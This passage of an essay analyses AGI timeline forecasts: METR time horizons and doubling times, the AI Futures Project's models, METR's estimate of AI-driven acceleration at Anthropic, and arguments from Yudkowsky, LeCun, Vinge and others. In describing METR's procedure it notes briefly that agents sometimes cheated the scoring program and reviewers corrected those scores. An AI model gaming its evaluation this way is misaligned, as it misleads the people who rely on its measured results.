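It is also unclear what a steeper line means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether ten points on an AI index represent the same improvement at 100 as at 160. Scores could therefore rise faster without the underlying ability improving faster, or the reverse. Past scores can still help predict future scores on the same index, but this uncertainty weakens any claim that AI itself is improving "twice as fast".

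### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids arbitrary points by measuring the difficulty of a task in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check whether the result meets it.
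2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts distort less. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for running code and other actions, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and correct the scores.
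4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ). Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%, and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵏ has to equal one quarter. If k were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the gap is often much larger. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

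The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's times are also those of newcomers, and someone who already knows a project well could often do the same work faster.

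METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. In May METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the newest models fail too few of the tasks.

For later models, forecasters have had to estimate horizons from other measures. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

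The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human times as exact, although some tasks had few or no successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

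*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a separate set of machine-learning tasks, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's. But it put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. Different sets of tasks can apparently give similar estimates of how fast AI is progressing but very different estimates of how far it has got.

### Turning a horizon into a date

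To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs the current horizon, the doubling time and a target horizon. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current horizon, so:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

These projections start from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours published in May 2026 and assume a working year of 2,000 hours. To reach three years of work, or 6,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 1,935, which is 10.9 doublings. At 5.5 months each, they would take 60 months, until about May 2031. To reach one year of work, the horizon needs only 9.3 doublings. At 4 months each, they would take 37 months, until about June 2029.

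Daniel Kokotajlo replaced his first pair of values with the second in early 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He was forecasting when an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive, meaning an AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table shows the number of months for each combination of values.

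| Doubling time | Target of three years | Target of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 60 | 51 |
| 4 months | 44 | 37 |

So Kokotajlo's revised judgments about two inputs move the date by nearly two years. Most of the shift comes from the doubling time, and he had data for changing it, since METR's new task set showed a faster trend and new models had stayed on it. He lowered the target because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a reason that is much harder for others to check. His own median for AC moved less, by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because he used a fuller model than this formula.

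The starting point matters less. Naam reads the Mythos Preview horizon as 4 hours instead of 3.1, which would make the date about six weeks earlier. Even if METR's horizons were 2.3 times too long, a possibility ErnestScribbler considered, the date would be less than five months later at the faster doubling time.

The target horizon is the weakest input to these projections. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. AC covers only coding, and no known horizon corresponds to AGI, which would also have to do work that involves other people, depends on knowing an organization well, or has no clear test of success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 1,000-fold difference is about ten doublings, which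 would take more than three years at four months each.

The formula's assumption that every doubling takes equally long matters about as much. Going from one-year to two-year projects may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two, which would make later doublings shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The one-year target then takes 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, for example because computing power grows more slowly, the target takes 57 months.

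The data so far don't settle which curve is right. METR found that an exponential fitted the results for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data would greatly change the estimate of where the curve levels off. But doublings have been faster since 2023 than over the whole period, which could be a single change of pace or part of a gradual speed-up. These two possibilities would look much the same for another year or so and then lead to very different dates for AGI.

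### The AI Futures Project's models

A simple extrapolation also leaves out feedback. If AI helps with AI research, better AI arrives sooner and helps even more. The AI Futures Project includes this feedback in its forecasts by using a computer model of AI progress.

The model tracks effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI speeds up coding and eventually reaches the AC milestone. AI also gets better at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Faster coding and better research taste improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute again. Several things limit this loop, including the need to train a new AI model before anyone benefits from a better algorithm. Adding this delay to the forecasting model in August reduced its estimate of the chance of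 a very fast takeoff.

The original version used METR's horizons to set the effective compute needed for AC. In August the group added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much faster software engineers at these companies work with AI than without it. The group now prefers coding uplift because they are less uncertain about how much uplift would correspond to AC than about how long a horizon would.

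A simplified version takes only three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles every 5 months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. If the target were the full model's 32x, AC would arrive only about three and a half months later.

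Here the starting point does matter, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study found uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey from April, the average answer was 4x. In the simplified version, AC is 44 months away with an uplift of 1.04x, 21 months with 2x and 13 months with 4x.

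The forecasts have changed several times since the group published its first scenario.

| Date | Main reason for the change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* scenario | AGI in 2027 |
| December 2025 | A new model with limits on power, data centers and chips | AC in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Faster horizon growth, and a lower target for Kokotajlo | AC in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
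| August 2026 | Coding uplift and revenue added | AC in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) likely in 2027 |

The December forecast was about four years later than the original. 一色, the editor of the Japanese site Deep Insider, explains that the original relied heavily on AI improving AI at a rate that would speed up without limit, while the new one included physical obstacles. The headline dates came from the model, and the forecasters' own views differed. Before the April revision, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

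The forecasters also disagree despite using the same model. In August, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance by April 2030. All these dates assume companies go as fast as the technology allows.

In August the group was somewhat encouraged that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for AC. I find this somewhat encouraging too, but all three describe the same few companies over the same few years. If something slowed those companies down, all three dates would probably be wrong.

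### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision was based on data that few outsiders had seen. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It interviewed staff and had access to information about training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

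Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Without them, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

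METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

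This attribution is less certain than the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He also thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

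Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because making one person faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a better method. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot used only one task and compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

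Using METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would historically have been. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

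They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gave a date of July or September 2027 for SAR, and extrapolating staff's reported uplift gave mid-2028. They also filtered the simulated futures from their full model, keeping only those in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May.

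The February date deserves little weight because it comes from a small and extreme part of a model that had just failed, and the forecasters could not confidently explain why. The simpler methods don't have this problem, but they project a change that is about a year old, at one company, onto work that AI has not yet done.

The episode also counts against the idea that surprises mainly happen to people who ignore the curves. Lifland and his colleagues follow them more closely than almost anyone, and according to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. They predicted the direction correctly but were surprised by a change in the slope, which an extrapolation depends on most.

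### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark trends may also be weak evidence of how well models do ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Naam makes the same objection with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that AI can do, with an 80% success rate, research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was predictable, because METR's tasks are neater than real work and the people it timed were newcomers. Naam notes earlier estimates that experts in a field work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would explain only part of the gap.

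A constant gap would delay the forecasts without refuting them. Even a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings, as Naam acknowledges, and seven doublings at four months each take a little over two years. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's figures seem to support the trend better at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were more successful on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. AI seems to be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming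 reliable, and employers need reliability if they want to replace a person.

Projection is hardest for work that depends on judgment. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Companies have improved their models quickly at coding and mathematics by training them on problems whose answers a program can check, but this is much harder to do for a skill such as choosing a research direction. AI may well learn such skills soon, but forecasters have no growth rate to project while its scores are still zero.

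## The view that decisive breakthroughs cannot be dated

Trends are most useful for forecasting skills that AI already has to some degree. Many researchers think AGI also depends on something that AI lacks entirely, such as an idea nobody has had yet, and existing trends don't show when somebody will have it. In the strongest version of this view, nobody knows how many such ideas AGI needs, so even after the next one arrived, nobody would know how close AGI was.

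On this view, no confident date for AGI is justified, whether early or late. The view does not imply that AGI is far off, since a discovery that nobody can date might come next year.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

The best-known statement of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, was answering people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before trying to make it safe.

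Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time, apparently because they did not want to look panicky. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky predicts that AGI will be preceded by many warning signs but no such alarm, because experts will keep disagreeing about what each sign means until AGI exists.

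One reason is that impressive results are ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. The tasks that AI masters first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. He still didn't know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and he thought nobody else did either.

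He also thinks most experts predict the date of an invention from their own knowledge and today's tools, when it actually depends on what the best-informed people in the world know. Tools also improve quickly. He guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that AI would not score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, which made the prediction look less safe, although it had not failed. Yudkowsky argues that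 people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be confident about what it will be unable to do in ten.

Yudkowsky's prediction about disagreement has held up well. He expected future skeptics to object that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do that, yet the researchers in the Cybernews poll still disagreed about whether AGI already existed or needed a fundamental breakthrough. Disagreement does not prove that every forecaster is wrong, however. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and he supports it mainly with historical evidence.

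### What Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi expected

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they achieved powered flight, that it was fifty years away. Wilbur was pessimistic, but the figure is doubtful. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has this wording but gives no source. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own account, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years.

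It was also brief. Wright made the remark after a summer of disappointing glider tests, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. By mid-December they had found an error in Smeaton's coefficient, a number in the lift formula that engineers had accepted for almost 150 years. They now had good reason to expect success, two years before their first powered flight.

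Yudkowsky's other main example is Enrico Fermi, who led the building of the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had been looking for a chain reaction for five years, recalled that early that year Fermi called it a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at 10%.

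At that point nobody had shown that splitting uranium released any neutrons. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that three teams, including Fermi's, had detected them by mid-March. Fermi therefore had evidence that a chain reaction might work more than three and a half years before the first reactor ran, on 2 December 1942 (American Nuclear Society, *Anniversary*). Yudkowsky believes that in 1940 Fermi still thought net power from fission was fifty years off, but says he did not keep the citation.

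Szilard may be a better example than Fermi. Few people had thought harder about the chain reaction, but by his own account he gave up on it in December 1938 and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same month, German chemists made the missing discovery, that uranium could split, and by late January he had asked for the patent back.

Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". But Rutherford explicitly limited this claim to the means and knowledge of the time, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. He was right about those means, and Weart notes that even the mechanisms Szilard was considering in the mid-1930s would not have worked.

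These cases support part of Yudkowsky's argument. Before the decisive result, the best experts could be wrong by decades. Afterward, the people closest to the work had two to four years in which they could see that success was a serious possibility, while most outsiders knew little about it. The cases can't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose famous mistakes. As he acknowledges, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

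### Ideas, thresholds and secrets

Fission surprised nuclear physicists for several reasons, which have different implications for forecasting. One is that the idea was unknown. Nobody was looking for fission in 1937, so no measurement of progress then could have shown when somebody would discover it.

Once physicists knew about fission, they knew to measure how many neutrons each fission released, but not whether there would be enough to sustain a chain reaction. A chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, even slightly more than one other to split, and dies out if the average is even slightly below one. The group at Columbia University in New York estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. A French team estimated between three and four, and Weart gives the true figure as about 2.5.

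AI may have a threshold of this kind, and nobody knows what loss or time horizon would be enough for AGI. A forecaster can still project the curve and assign a probability to each possible threshold. More computing power always brings a threshold closer, but it may not help produce a missing idea.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a "one algorithm" argument that covers both possibilities. Intelligence might be conceptually simple, which could explain why evolution found it fairly quickly. If researchers have not found the algorithm yet, finding it could cause a sudden jump. If deep learning already is that algorithm, the remaining work is mostly to run it on enough hardware. AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare.

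That rarity applies to measures on which there was already some progress. AI Impacts treats measures that start at zero separately, such as the number of scooters in the world. It doubts that an important ability would go from nothing to a high level at once, since some older technology would usually already do the same job slightly worse. Someone who expects AGI to depend on a missing idea has to explain why it would be an exception.

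Progress can also surprise people because somebody kept it secret. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, but they did not publish the result. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many, and turned to deuterium, which they never got enough of. The British also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. An expert who relied on the journals in 1941 would have had good reason to expect a reactor later than Fermi did.

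AI companies keep secrets too. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public saw it. Sarma and colleagues point out that unpublished techniques make algorithmic improvements hard to forecast, and that progress could speed up rapidly inside AI companies before it had much effect on the economy. A fixed delay also hides more when progress is faster. If companies hold back their models for six months while AI improves at twice its old pace, the public is unaware of advances that would once have taken a year.

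Yudkowsky gives substantial probability to AGI arriving with few signs visible outside the project that builds it. But secrecy is the easiest of these problems to fix, because an outside group with access to a company's unreleased models can tell forecasters about them, as METR did at Anthropic. Forecasters can't learn about an idea this way before someone has had it.

### What current AI might be missing

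Yann LeCun has been the most prominent advocate of the missing-ideas view in 2025 and 2026. He left Meta and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs, that has raised over $1 billion to pursue his alternative, so he has a stake in being right. In May 2025 he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

Yann LeCun thinks the main missing piece is a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. An AI with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks almost none of today's AI agents can do this. He also wants AI to have persistent memory, planning and reasoning.

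He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he presented again in Paris in September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). A language model predicts the next word, while JEPA learns an abstract representation of its surroundings from observation. It is meant to predict what matters about a scene without predicting every detail.

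LeCun's favorite evidence is the gap between AI's language ability and its physical skill. He said in Seoul in October that no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, yet a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)).

LeCun also compares the amount of data that language models and children take in. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, which he puts at roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 terabytes in total. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*.

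The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than he suggests. Much of what a child sees is nearly the same from moment to moment, so a terabyte of vision may be much less informative than a terabyte of text. People born blind take in far less visual data and are no less intelligent. Language models also no longer learn only by imitating text.

Other researchers name different gaps. According to the same IT之家 article, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius, and that AI needs to develop physical intuition by running simulations in virtual environments before it writes equations or code. Some of the researchers whom Sarma and colleagues call "paradigm shift advocates" want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit facts and rules. Another suggested gap is continual learning, the ability to keep getting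 better at a job through experience, as a new employee does.

These researchers agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is. Their disagreement makes each diagnosis less convincing, and it is also what one would expect if the missing idea were unknown.

Some people who hold this view do give dates. LeCun said in April that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI. This forecast sets a fairly firm earliest date. According to Sarma and colleagues, the paradigm-shift group's dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Someone who really thought the missing ideas could not be dated would have trouble ruling out an early date such as 2028.

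### A model of random breakthroughs

A simple model shows how much a forecaster can say about discoveries that nobody can date. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every 2.5 years, and are no more likely in one month than in another. If AGI needs only one more, the chance that it arrives within t years is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2.5)

This reaches 50% after 1.7 years. If AGI needs three, the forecaster has to subtract the chance of having had none, one or two by then. With x = t/2.5:

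P(t) = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2)

The table shows the number of years until the probability of AGI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the last two rows, the forecaster does not know how many breakthroughs AGI needs, but the average is still three.

| Breakthroughs needed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.3 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Three | 2.8 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| One to five, all equally likely | 1.3 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
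| Unknown, with each having a one-in-three chance of being the last | 0.8 | 5.2 | 17.3 |

Not knowing how many breakthroughs AGI needs widens the range of possible arrival dates in both directions. The chance of AGI within two years is about 5% if it needs exactly three breakthroughs, but about 16% if it needs anywhere from one to five. So uncertainty about what is missing is a poor reason to dismiss early dates.

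The last row is closest to Yudkowsky's argument. He expects that after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more are needed for AGI. In this version of the model, a breakthrough that isn't the last doesn't change the forecast. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar point with a 20-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls, including just before the 1. AGI could likewise seem equally far away every year until it arrived, even if no one had made a mistake.

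Even here the forecast is informative, because it gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between about ten months and 17 years from now. Its weak point is the assumed rate of breakthroughs, which I chose only for illustration. There is no agreed definition of a breakthrough, and if breakthroughs come every five years instead of every 2.5, every number in the table doubles. A forecaster who was also unsure of the rate would need a wider range.

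### Do many researchers make progress smooth?

One reply is that thousands of people work on AI, so if one of them misses an idea, another will probably find it soon. In March 1939, for example, three teams detected neutrons, so the date of that discovery would have changed little if Fermi's experiment had failed.

Progress is also smoother if it consists of many small advances. Suppose AGI needs 30 advances that arrive every three months on average, instead of three that arrive every 2.5 years. The average wait is 7.5 years in both cases, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile shrinks from 2.8–13.3 years to 5.8–9.3 years, because early and late arrivals mostly cancel out. This is probably the best explanation of how unpredictable discoveries can produce a fairly steady trend.

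But researchers who work in parallel can all be waiting for the same thing. The three teams found the neutrons within such a short time of each other because they had all just heard about fission. Before that, having three teams had not helped, since none of them was looking for fission. Adding researchers makes discoveries more frequent, but it doesn't turn one large missing idea into 30 small ones. In the model, doubling the rate halves all the waiting times, so the ratio between the wait for the 90% date and the wait for the 10% date stays the same.

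Parallel work also helps less if everyone tries the same approach. LeCun complains that companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models will reach human-level intelligence. If he is right that they won't, much of this effort is making progress smoother on an approach that does not lead to AGI. So the disagreement is about whether AGI still requires mostly many small improvements or a few large ideas. Past progress has been smooth, which suggests many small improvements, but this is evidence only about the abilities that AI has already gained.

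### Have current methods stalled?

Sarma and colleagues group under one heading the claims that current methods will plateau and that they will not be sufficient for AGI. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts much more strongly against the first claim than against the second.

Anyone who expected a plateau by now was wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The gains at OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026 don't look like a plateau either. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that companies will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The early end of that range has arrived, and progress has not visibly slowed.

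It is less clear that "current methods" produced all this progress. Reasoning models were a real change in how AI works, and progress sped up around when they appeared. Supporters of the breakthrough view could count them as one of the missing ideas, but they would then have to admit that the idea arrived quickly and that companies built it on top of language models. LeCun would probably say that reasoning models did not supply what he thinks is missing.

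The claim that language models are not sufficient is harder to test. LeCun grants that they do very well at coding and mathematics but attributes this to the predictable sequences in those fields, so further success there hardly counts against him. A coding agent can also run its program, read the error message and undo a mistake, so it needs to predict consequences less than a robot carrying a glass does. A robot that could do unfamiliar housework without special training would be much stronger evidence about world models.

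The definition of AGI also matters. Even if LeCun is right about robots, AGI as LEAP defines it could still arrive, because that definition leaves out physical tasks. A missing world model would delay HLMI more than it would delay LEAP's version of AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long chains of steps. But they say that designing tests to separate real generalization from sophisticated pattern-matching is an unsolved problem.

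Some skeptics go further and argue that current AI cannot invent the methods that would replace it. The evidence is mixed, since AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but mostly by assisting people. The model's forecast depends heavily on whether AI also speeds up the search for new ideas. Suppose AGI needs three breakthroughs. If AI makes them arrive 1.7 times as often, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated for progress at Anthropic, the median wait falls from 6.7 years to 3.9. If AI speeds up only the coding, the median stays close to 6.7.

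## The view that AGI is inevitable, and whether that is a forecast

Someone who thinks nobody can predict when the missing ideas will be found may still be sure that somebody will find them. On this view, AGI must come eventually, whatever particular people choose or discover, and a war, a bankrupt company or a cautious government could only change the date.

The idea is older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who derived a "law of acceleration" from the doubling of coal production. In 1909 Adams predicted that technological progress would be close to infinitely fast by 2025.

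Fisher and Severini separate "strong" transformationalists, who think technology is certain to transform humanity, from "weak" ones, who think it is only likely to. Weak transformationalists are making an ordinary forecast, but it is less clear what strong ones are predicting, because most arguments for inevitability include little about timing.

### The arguments and their premises

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made the modern case that AGI is inevitable. In a 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry on *Singularity*, he wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." He used "singularity" for the point beyond which nobody could foresee what would happen. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought people could be surer of this outcome than of the technical steps toward it.

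Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave fuller reasons. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Technological progress keeps accelerating, and computer hardware in particular has improved very steadily.
2. Machines more intelligent than people would design still better machines, and do it faster.
3. Every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets it first.
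4. So if superhuman intelligence is possible, people will create it.

The second premise, often called the intelligence explosion, is mostly about what happens after AGI. The claim that AGI will arrive at all rests on accelerating technology and on competition.

Competition also works as an argument by itself, and it is probably the version people use most today. The philosopher David Chalmers heard it from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, since this would only make it likelier that a foreign power built it first. Spelled out, the argument is:

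1. Whoever builds AGI first gains a great advantage over everyone else.
2. Several companies or countries are able to build it.
3. None of them can be sure that the others will stop.
4. So each expects to lose by stopping without preventing AGI, and at least one will carry on.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies more on history. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create better ones, so it speeds up exponentially.
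2. Technology is an evolutionary process, and it continues the biological one.
3. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. When it does, another method takes over.
4. So computing power per dollar will keep growing exponentially and will pass that of the human brain.
5. Researchers will get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design.

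Kurzweil's later books extend the law back to the Big Bang, and he has called the Singularity humanity's destiny. Fisher and Severini note that critics often accuse him of making a religious argument.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, is much more careful. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is a conditional statement, and it leads to AGI only with two further premises:

1. If scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
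2. Development will not effectively cease.
3. Some possible technology could provide human-level machine intelligence.
4. So people will obtain it.

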